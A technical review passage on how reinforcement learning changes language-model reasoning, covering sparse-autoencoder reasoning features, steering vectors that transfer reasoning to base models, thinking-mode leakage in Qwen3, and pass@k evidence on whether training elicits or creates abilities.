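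Sparse autoencoders usually have many more features than x has dimensions. Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50, with k = 3, so that the features would act as broad categories. Their inputs were the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each of about 430,000 sentences. They then had OpenAI's o4-mini name each category from sample sentences. The names for one 7-billion-parameter model include "Listing Given Data", "Stepwise Analysis" and "Performing Calculation Steps".

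Such names need some caution, because a feature that seems to represent reflection may just detect the word "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that were more active on reasoning text than on other text. In 22 setups, between 45 and 90 percent of these features responded when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning.

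Venhoff and colleagues average over whole sentences, which may make their categories less sensitive to single words. A person named 15 of the categories without seeing o4-mini's names, and eight of the person's names matched o4-mini's while six partly matched. The names don't affect the hybrid, which only needs the categories to be useful for steering.

### Steering a base model with a reasoning model

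The paper's 2026 revision trains one vector per category by imitation. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions, and the training code finds tokens where the base model would most likely have written something else. The autoencoder assigns each of these positions a category c, and steering changes the stream to

h′ = h + α(h, c) V_c

Here V_c is the category's vector, and α is a small trained network that sets its strength. Training raises the probability of the reasoning model's next token while the base model's weights stay frozen. As with the gated vectors of Cai and colleagues, the vector's strength depends on the current token.

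Training found these vectors by searching for directions that have the desired effect, whereas the backtracking direction came from the base model's own activations. The vectors therefore show that the base model's later layers can respond usefully to them, but not that the base model represented these categories beforehand. The method also trains many parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 15 vectors contain 53,760 numbers, and the first layer of the strength network has about 1.8 million weights.

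To solve a new problem, the reasoning model reads the text at every token, and the autoencoder uses its activations to choose a category. The base model receives the matching vector at a minority of tokens. The table gives the average share of the gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid recovered:

| Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning from a base model (four Open-Reasoner-Zero models) | about 76% | 5–12% |
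| Distilled from R1 (four models) | about 11% | 12–24% |
| QwQ-32B (supervised training and reinforcement learning) | about 20% | 22–29% |

Steering reproduced the effects of reinforcement learning much better than those of distillation, even though the distilled models triggered it more often. Cai and colleagues found a similar contrast with fixed vectors. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found the same contrast in the reasoning models' own outputs, by comparing the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training. The probabilities hardly changed at over 83 percent of positions with the reinforcement learning method DAPO and over 98 percent with a more restrictive method, while supervised fine-tuning changed them at many more positions.

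The 76 percent probably includes some gain that a better prompt would have provided. The base model and the hybrid were asked only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues kept the base prompt minimal so that it wouldn't trigger reasoning by itself. Giving the base model the step-by-step instruction would show how much of the gap remains without the vectors.

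### How much work the reasoning model does

In the original October 2025 version, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4 percent on MATH-500 without guidance and 84.4 percent with guidance from QwQ-32B, which itself scored 86.4 percent. The hybrid therefore recovered 91 percent of the gap between the two models, whereas the revision gives an average of about 20 percent for the same pair.

In that first version, the reasoning model determined which steered token to keep as well as when to steer. The program tried each vector at several strengths and over several stretches of text, then kept the steered token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The revision also changed the prompt and the training, so the drop can't be attributed to this selection alone. Still, a hybrid in which the reasoning model picks among candidate tokens is weak evidence about what the base model can do.

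The October version also included a general vector, trained on random samples of the reasoning model's solutions. Three controls show how much the category vectors added to it:

| Setup | MATH-500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | – |
| General vector only | 76.8 | 58% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2 | 60% |
| General vector and category vectors, with categories chosen at random | 77.8 | 63% |
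| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 91% |

Applying the right category at the right time added about 7 points, which supports the claim that timing matters. But the general vector, which involves no choice of category, supplied 13.4 of the hybrid's 21 points. None of these controls isolated the effect of the reasoning model's token selection.

The small number of vectors doesn't rule out that the reasoning model passes on answers through its steering choices, though there is no sign that it does. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors carry too little information to determine the right tokens across hundreds of problems, but the choices of when to steer and which vector to use also carry information. If the hybrid steers 50 of 500 tokens, the choice of positions can carry up to about 235 bits and the choice among 15 categories another 195, while specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only 10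 bits.

A more likely concern is that a few well-chosen tokens can change the outcome. The Qwen team tested this without vectors in *Sparse but Critical*. As the base model wrote, they replaced a small fraction of its tokens with ones sampled from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose towards the trained model's level as they replaced more tokens. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

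So the base model can carry out much of a solution if something else makes the important choices. Those choices may be more than a small part of reasoning. In one of the revision's examples, the base model got a maximisation problem wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then found the correct answer, 17. It had to doubt its first answer at the right time, which required some sign that the answer was wrong. If the reasoning model supplied that sign, it did more than determine when to use the base model's skills.

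### Tracking features during reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used sparse autoencoders to track what changes during training. Two separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, which makes their features hard to compare. The researchers therefore trained one autoencoder on activations from 13 checkpoints of the same run, including the starting model. This method, Fixed-SAE Track, keeps every feature's direction the same throughout. If ā_f(t) is the average strength of feature f at checkpoint t, its change over the run is

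Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

Training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest changes were near the output, and most of the strengthening happened within the first 50 of 600 steps. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of new steps and the marks around LaTeX formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker.

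Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features' directions to the starting model as a constant vector, and scored the answers both with and without the format requirement:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With the constant vector | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

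According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80 percent of the performance gain. In this table it recovers all of the gain on the strict score, but most of that gain comes from formatting. When answers are scored regardless of format, training added 3.3 points and steering added 5.8, and both differences are well within the margin of error. The experiment provides good evidence that a constant vector can reproduce a change in formatting, but little evidence about reasoning.

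It also describes a short run. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy on answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and the required format can't explain that improvement. A few worked examples in the prompt also gave the untrained model much of the gain from reinforcement learning on easy problems, but less of it on hard ones. They raised its accuracy from 39.6 to 74.8 percent on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning reached 76.0 percent, and from 36.0 to 45.2 percent on MATH-500, where reinforcement learning reached 61.4 percent.

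The researchers also found a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model cut its GSM8K accuracy, scored without regard to format, from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a percentage point. Removing the arithmetic features made almost no difference on general-knowledge questions. These results are firmer evidence of what a feature does than its name is, because they show what happens when the feature is removed.

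But adding the same features to the starting model as a constant direction didn't reproduce the gain. Holding them at a fixed strength did slightly better, adding about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the starting model. Du and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on a computation the model has to sustain, and that a constant vector can't replace it.

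A constant vector could still work. The autoencoder learned its directions to reconstruct activations, not to improve answers. Meral and colleagues' trained vectors, for example, worked far better than vectors computed from average differences in activations. A vector trained on the reward might help the model keep the arithmetic features active without pointing in the direction of any of them.

### Reinforcement learning with thinking switched off

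The chat template switches off a Qwen3 model's thinking mode by inserting an empty thinking block, an opening and a closing marker with only blank lines between them. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning with thinking mode off teaches new reasoning or brings back the thinking that the template suppresses.

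Training Qwen3-8B with thinking off raised its accuracy on 90 AIME problems from 17 to 43 percent. Its solutions grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many phrases like "wait" and "let me check". With thinking on, the original model scored 74 percent.

To find out whether this resemblance explained the gain, Zhu and colleagues ran the original model over the same text in both modes and compared its activations. At each layer they kept the average difference and the seven directions in which the remaining differences varied most. These eight directions, the columns of a matrix Q, form the "think subspace". While one model wrote a solution, the other read the same tokens, and the researchers swapped only the part of the stream inside the subspace:

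h ← h + QQᵀ(h_other − h)

They made this swap in every layer but the last, with two controls of the same size. One used the eight directions in which ordinary activations vary most, and the other used random directions.

| Subspace swapped | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Think subspace | 75% | 50% |
| High-variance directions | 22% | 25% |
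| Random directions | −3% | 10% |

Each score comes from 180 solutions, so the smaller percentages are mostly noise. The 10 percent transfer with random directions, for example, is about four extra correct answers. But removing 75 percent of the gain is a large effect, and the researchers got it with a subspace built from the original model alone. The average difference by itself accounted for only 22 percent, so a single direction isn't enough to explain the gain.

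They traced the signal to a small number of attention heads that attend to the empty thinking block. When they blocked the 5 percent of heads that attend to it most from doing so, the original model's activations moved 78 percent of the way towards thinking mode, measured along the average difference. Blocking randomly chosen heads moved them 3 percent. The researchers then replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with that head's output in the trained model. One head in layer 18 reproduced 44 percent of the shift that training had caused.

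The head experiments show that training acts partly through the heads that suppress thinking, but they measured activations on fixed text, not accuracy. Only the subspace swap tested the accuracy gain.

A constant vector could also restore much of the thinking. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the original model's average activations with thinking off from those with thinking on, and added the difference at layer 18. This raised the original model's accuracy from 19 to 60 percent, more than reinforcement learning did, although the solutions averaged 15,800 tokens. With the vector at half strength, the model used "wait" and similar phrases about as often as the trained model but scored only 29 percent, so reinforcement learning evidently did more than make the model reflect more often.

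The reward did not depend directly on thinking, but it still favoured it because the original model's correct solutions to a problem tended to look slightly more like thinking-mode text than its wrong ones. Policy gradients reinforce that difference. One update computed from these solutions moved the model towards its thinking mode, but the shift disappeared when the researchers shuffled the advantages among the solutions to each problem.

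Qwen3 had learned its thinking mode in earlier post-training, so these experiments show that reinforcement learning revived a behaviour from that training, not one that pretraining alone had produced. The experiments also give more reason to suspect that some of Cai and colleagues' vectors partly restored the thinking mode of their Qwen3 student models.

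## Whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities or creates them

In their first paper on steering vectors, Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning skills the base model already has and creates no fundamentally new ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Training only the vectors recovers nearly all of the gain from full fine-tuning.
2. A fixed vector can only strengthen what the frozen network already computes.
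3. The ability was therefore already in the base model.
4. Full fine-tuning, which reaches about the same score, therefore also only brings out existing abilities.

The scores roughly support the first step, although the share recovered drops to 84 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when every model uses greedy decoding. The other steps depend on what a constant vector can do and on what it means for an ability to be "already there".

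### Whether a constant can create something new

Sinii and colleagues call the second step a working assumption. As a general rule it is false, because a constant can change what a nonlinear unit computes. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + b)

With b = 0, the unit is active when either input is 1, and with b = −1, it is active only when both are. Changing the bias lets the unit detect a combination it didn't detect before, even though the weights are the same.

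In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved a much stronger result. They studied a network with one hidden layer,

y(x) = Σ Aᵢ φ(Bᵢx + bᵢ)

in which the weights A and B are random and frozen, and training can change only the biases b. The function φ is a nonlinearity such as max(0, ·). Choose any continuous function on a bounded region, any margin of error and any probability short of certainty. If the hidden layer is wide enough, then with at least that probability some setting of the biases brings the network within the margin everywhere in the region.

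The proof starts from a small, fully trained network that approximates the function. A wide enough random layer will contain, by chance, units whose weights are close to those in the small network. The biases then switch off all the other units by making their inputs too negative to activate them. The required width is enormous. If a unit has ten weights and each has a 1 percent chance of being close enough, only about one random unit in 10²⁰ will do. Williams and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as proof that a solution exists, not as an estimate of the width needed.

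Their experiments needed far less. They used a network with 32,000 hidden units, kept its random weights fixed, and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits or items of clothing. On most of the tasks, training only the biases worked about as well as full training, which changed about 25 million parameters.

The random network's ability to read digits came from the labelled images, and training stored it in 32,000 constants. The steering vectors for Qwen2.5-7B contain 100,352 constants, so their number alone doesn't rule out that they store something new.

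Sinii and colleagues' vectors, however, are less flexible than the biases in the digit-recognition experiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector of 4,096 numbers feeds a block with 14,336 hidden units, so it can't switch each unit on or off independently. Competition maths also seems much harder to store in constants than digit recognition. The theorem shows that the second step needs evidence, but doesn't make it likely that the vectors taught the model new mathematics.

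The best evidence for the second step comes from much smaller updates. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, training just 392 numbers recovered 70 percent of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At two bytes each, those numbers take up 784 bytes, about as much as 130 words of English. A hint of that length can help someone who already knows algebra but can't teach it to a beginner.

Research on prefix-tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few vectors placed before the prompt, suggests the same conclusion. According to *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), earlier work by Petrov and colleagues found that such a prefix can only bias the output of an attention layer, which makes it closely similar to a steering vector. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds that if a model has learned to predict tosses of coins with all kinds of bias, a prefix can make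 it predict as if the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, even if that exact coin never came up in training. But a prefix may be unable to make the model treat two particular coins as equally likely, since a long run of evidence tends to favour one of them. It also can't teach a substantially new task. These limits don't carry over exactly to steering vectors, which can be added at every layer.

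Cai and colleagues' evidence that fixed vectors rely on later nonlinear layers is consistent with reinforcement learning either creating abilities or eliciting them. The later layers turn a constant vector into different changes for different inputs, which is more than strengthening a feature. But those layers are frozen, so training did not change how they compute.

### Three meanings of "latent"

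The third step says that the ability was already in the model, or latent. This can mean at least three things, each of which calls for a different test:

| An ability is latent if | Test |
|---|---|
| A small update is enough to produce it | Train a few numbers and measure accuracy |
| The model already shows it, but rarely | Sample many solutions and look for correct ones |
| The model's activations represent what it requires | Find the representation, then add or remove it |

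An ability can be latent in one of these senses and not in the others. The random image network needed updates to only about 0.1 percent of its parameters to read digits, but before training it could read them no better than any other random network. A model that guesses repeatedly on a four-option question will soon give the right answer, even if it represents nothing about the subject. The Llama base model that Ward and colleagues studied had a direction associated with backtracking, but it didn't backtrack even when they added more of that direction.

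The accuracy of trained vectors is direct evidence only of what small updates can do. If "latent" means that a small update can produce the ability, the third step restates the first. To learn more about the base model, researchers have to sample from it or examine its internals.

### From the vectors to full fine-tuning

Even if the vectors only bring out existing skills, full fine-tuning could reach the same score by teaching new ones. Suppose a base model solves 20 of 100 problems. Vectors might raise this to 40 by making the model more careful, and full fine-tuning might raise it to 40 by teaching a method that the model lacked. The average score would be the same, so the fourth step doesn't follow from the third.

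Experiments on the fully trained model are better evidence. Fixed vectors could reproduce more than 85 percent of its gain on most tasks, and the strongest component of each weight change alone preserved nearly all of its accuracy. In earlier work, Cai and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning.

One would expect small, simple changes if reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing abilities, but such changes can still hold a lot of information. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 change to every weight matrix has about 3 million parameters. If copying recovers 85 percent of the gain, any new abilities could also be in the other 15 percent.

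A more direct test is whether the fully trained model solves problems that the base model can't solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

### Counting solved problems with pass@k

The usual measure for this is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

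1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown. Researchers sample n solutions, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible choices that contain no correct solution. Suppose 2 of 10 solutions are correct and k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three solutions, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. Putting p = 2/10 into the first formula gives 49 percent, because that shortcut comes out too low on average. The final score is the average over all problems.

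A model can get better at one attempt and worse at many. Here is a made-up test with two problems:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score, but the trained model has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

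### Base models catch up after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on six maths tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and visual reasoning gave similar results.

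On AIME24, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, which Sinii and colleagues use, and found only small differences between them.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking numbers at random would solve about 23 percent of the problems with 256 attempts per problem and 64 percent with 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in less than 5 percent of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model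 did so for five of the six problems they could judge. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results also support the conclusion that the base model's success is not just luck, since it is very hard to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

They also checked that pass@k can detect when training expands a model's range of abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. Distillation provides solutions from a stronger model, while ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the model's own attempts.

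The trained model loses some coverage because its attempts are less diverse. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves in one attempt but can solve given many. Training can commit the model to one approach to such a problem and remove a rarer approach that worked.

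These results favour the elicitation claim in the sampling sense, at least for the models Yue and colleagues tested. They don't show whether trained vectors have the same effect. Sinii and colleagues report only average accuracy, which doesn't measure coverage. Their 32 attempts per problem on AIME and AMC would be enough to compute pass@32 for the base model, the model with trained vectors and the fully fine-tuned model. If the model with vectors solved problems that the base model still failed after many more attempts, that would be good evidence against the assumption that vectors only amplify existing abilities.

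### The tokens that make the difference

If reinforcement learning only made likely solutions more likely, one could get the same effect without training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with power sampling, which tries to draw whole solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their original probabilities. A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

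On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4 percent. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did no better than greedy decoding. It also increased the share of AIME solutions with no final answer from 12 to 22 percent, so the sampling procedure may have failed on long solutions. These results are therefore stronger evidence against power sampling as a substitute for training than against the idea of sharpening.

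Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write solutions with occasional help from the trained one. At each token, they compared the two models' most likely choices. Where the choices differed, they used the trained model's token, and everywhere else they sampled from the base model. They tested this on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
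| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Taking about 4 percent of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90 percent of the gain. The opening word accounted for a good part of this, as the word "To" did in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. The trained model's later choices added more, while using the base model's own top token at the same points gave much less. Inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit either.

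Like Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid models, this supports a middle position. The base model has most of the relevant skills, but the few choices it doesn't make reliably may require something it hasn't learned.

The experiment also weakens another argument for elicitation. Yue and colleagues measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity:

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t) )

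where T is the number of tokens in the solution and p(y_t) is the base model's probability for token t. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities as low as the base model's more typical solutions. They infer that the base model could already have produced this reasoning. But perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose the base model gives 4 percent of the tokens a probability of 0.2 and is almost certain of the rest. The perplexity is then only 7 percent higher than if it were certain of every token. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even if the base model would usually go wrong at the points that matter.

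The mixed decoding also had better coverage than the trained model, solving 67.5 percent of the problems at 256 attempts compared with 61.4 percent. So higher accuracy doesn't have to come with a loss of coverage. But mixed decoding takes more compute, because both models have to run at every token.

### Controlled tests of new strategies

An ordinary language model's pretraining data is so large that it is hard to know whether a strategy is new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem by teaching a small model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. The numbers 0 to 10 had new names, which changed from problem to problem, and every result was the remainder after division by 11.

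There were two types of problem. In an evaluation problem, the model might have to start with 5, add 3 and multiply by 4, which gives 32, or 10 after taking the remainder. In an inversion problem, it would get the result 10 and have to find the starting number. The forward strategy, which suits evaluation problems, applies the operations in order, while the backward strategy, which suits inversion problems, starts from the result and undoes them.

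Krishnamurthy and colleagues first used supervised training to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct one strategy or both, on problems with 2 to 5 steps. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems with 6 to 9 steps. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning:

| Strategies taught | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
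| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both, chosen at random | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The model that had learned both strategies quickly came to use the right one for each type of problem. Models that had learned only one never discovered the other. On problems their strategy didn't suit, their accuracy was 11 or 12 percent, compared with 9 percent for random guessing among 11 symbols. Most of the rewards on those problems probably came from lucky guesses, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing useful to strengthen.

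The improvement from 38.9 to 96.0 percent was large but needed no new strategy. If a problem has about 7.5 steps and errors are independent, accuracy per step rose from about 88 to 99.5 percent. The improvement appeared only when reinforcement learning used longer problems than the supervised training. When it used problems of 2 to 5 steps, accuracy on longer problems fell.

These runs were short and used LoRA and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so longer or less constrained training might have found more. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) as a possible exception. In that work, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that longer training expands what a model can solve.

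### Combining old skills into new ones

A model could also gain a new ability by combining skills it already has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with chains of small problems, where the answer to one is an input to the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if supervised training had included two-part chains. If supervised training had included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts.

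Yuan, Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They report that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills by composing existing ones. Their test asks a model to predict the results of transforming strings. For example, a model that knows one function that reverses a string and another that doubles each letter might have to apply one to the output of the other.

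*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives stronger evidence because it controls all of pretraining. A transformer learned chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, and reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more samples. Rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised training on a model's own correct solutions, helped at first and then levelled off.

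On mathematics problems, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models were much less able to combine skills. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 percent, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different strategy.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because small improvements on each step compound into a large improvement on the whole problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1024 is about 0.1 percent. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95 percent, the model solves the problem in a single attempt 36 percent of the time. This would count as a new ability under any practical sampling test, even though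 training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

Whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve the 20-step problem depends on the training problems. Training on that problem alone would teach the model almost nothing, because it would almost never produce a correct solution. But the same model solves a three-step problem one time in eight, which is often enough to learn from, and as it improves it can start to solve longer problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum can extend what a model can solve. A model that never combines its skills, even on short problems, would have no correct solutions to learn from. That may be why Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model needed a few two-part examples.

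### How far the results apply to frontier systems

The language models in the steering-vector experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and Sinii and colleagues report a Llama run of 314 updates. They acknowledge that other tasks may need more capacity than vectors have. Most of the training problems were maths questions with a single short answer, which a model can attempt without using tools or getting feedback along the way.

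Model size alone may not make much difference, since Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover at 32 billion parameters. A larger pretrained model should also have more skills for reinforcement learning to elicit. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, though that trend may partly reflect how easy GSM8K is for larger models.

The amount and kind of training are more likely to matter. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning. The composition experiments show how this could happen, since each round of training can make slightly harder problems learnable. A result from a few hundred updates on a fixed set of maths problems is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model that has had far more training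 on many kinds of task.

The test would also be hard to run on a frontier system. Most developers don't release the base model, so outsiders can't compare its pass@k with that of the trained version. Even with access, they would have trouble defining a new ability. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* points out that it is hard to say what is substantially novel for a model when its pretraining data is known only indirectly.

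### Testing what a model can do

Yue and colleagues warn that average scores can underestimate a model's potential, because a model may fail a hard problem in a few attempts but solve it when given many more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10 percent of the AIME problems in one attempt, 13 percent in one attempt that began with the word "Alright", and 30 percent with 16 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score to 19 percent. A pre-release test that reported only the 10 percent score would understate what users could get from the same weights with modest effort. The steering-vector results also suggest that much of the gain from training requires changing only a tiny part of the model.

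A high pass@k can mislead in the other direction. It counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is right, but a user still has to find that attempt. A programmer with good unit tests can do this easily, but someone with 256 different answers to a maths problem and no way to check them may be little better off than with one.
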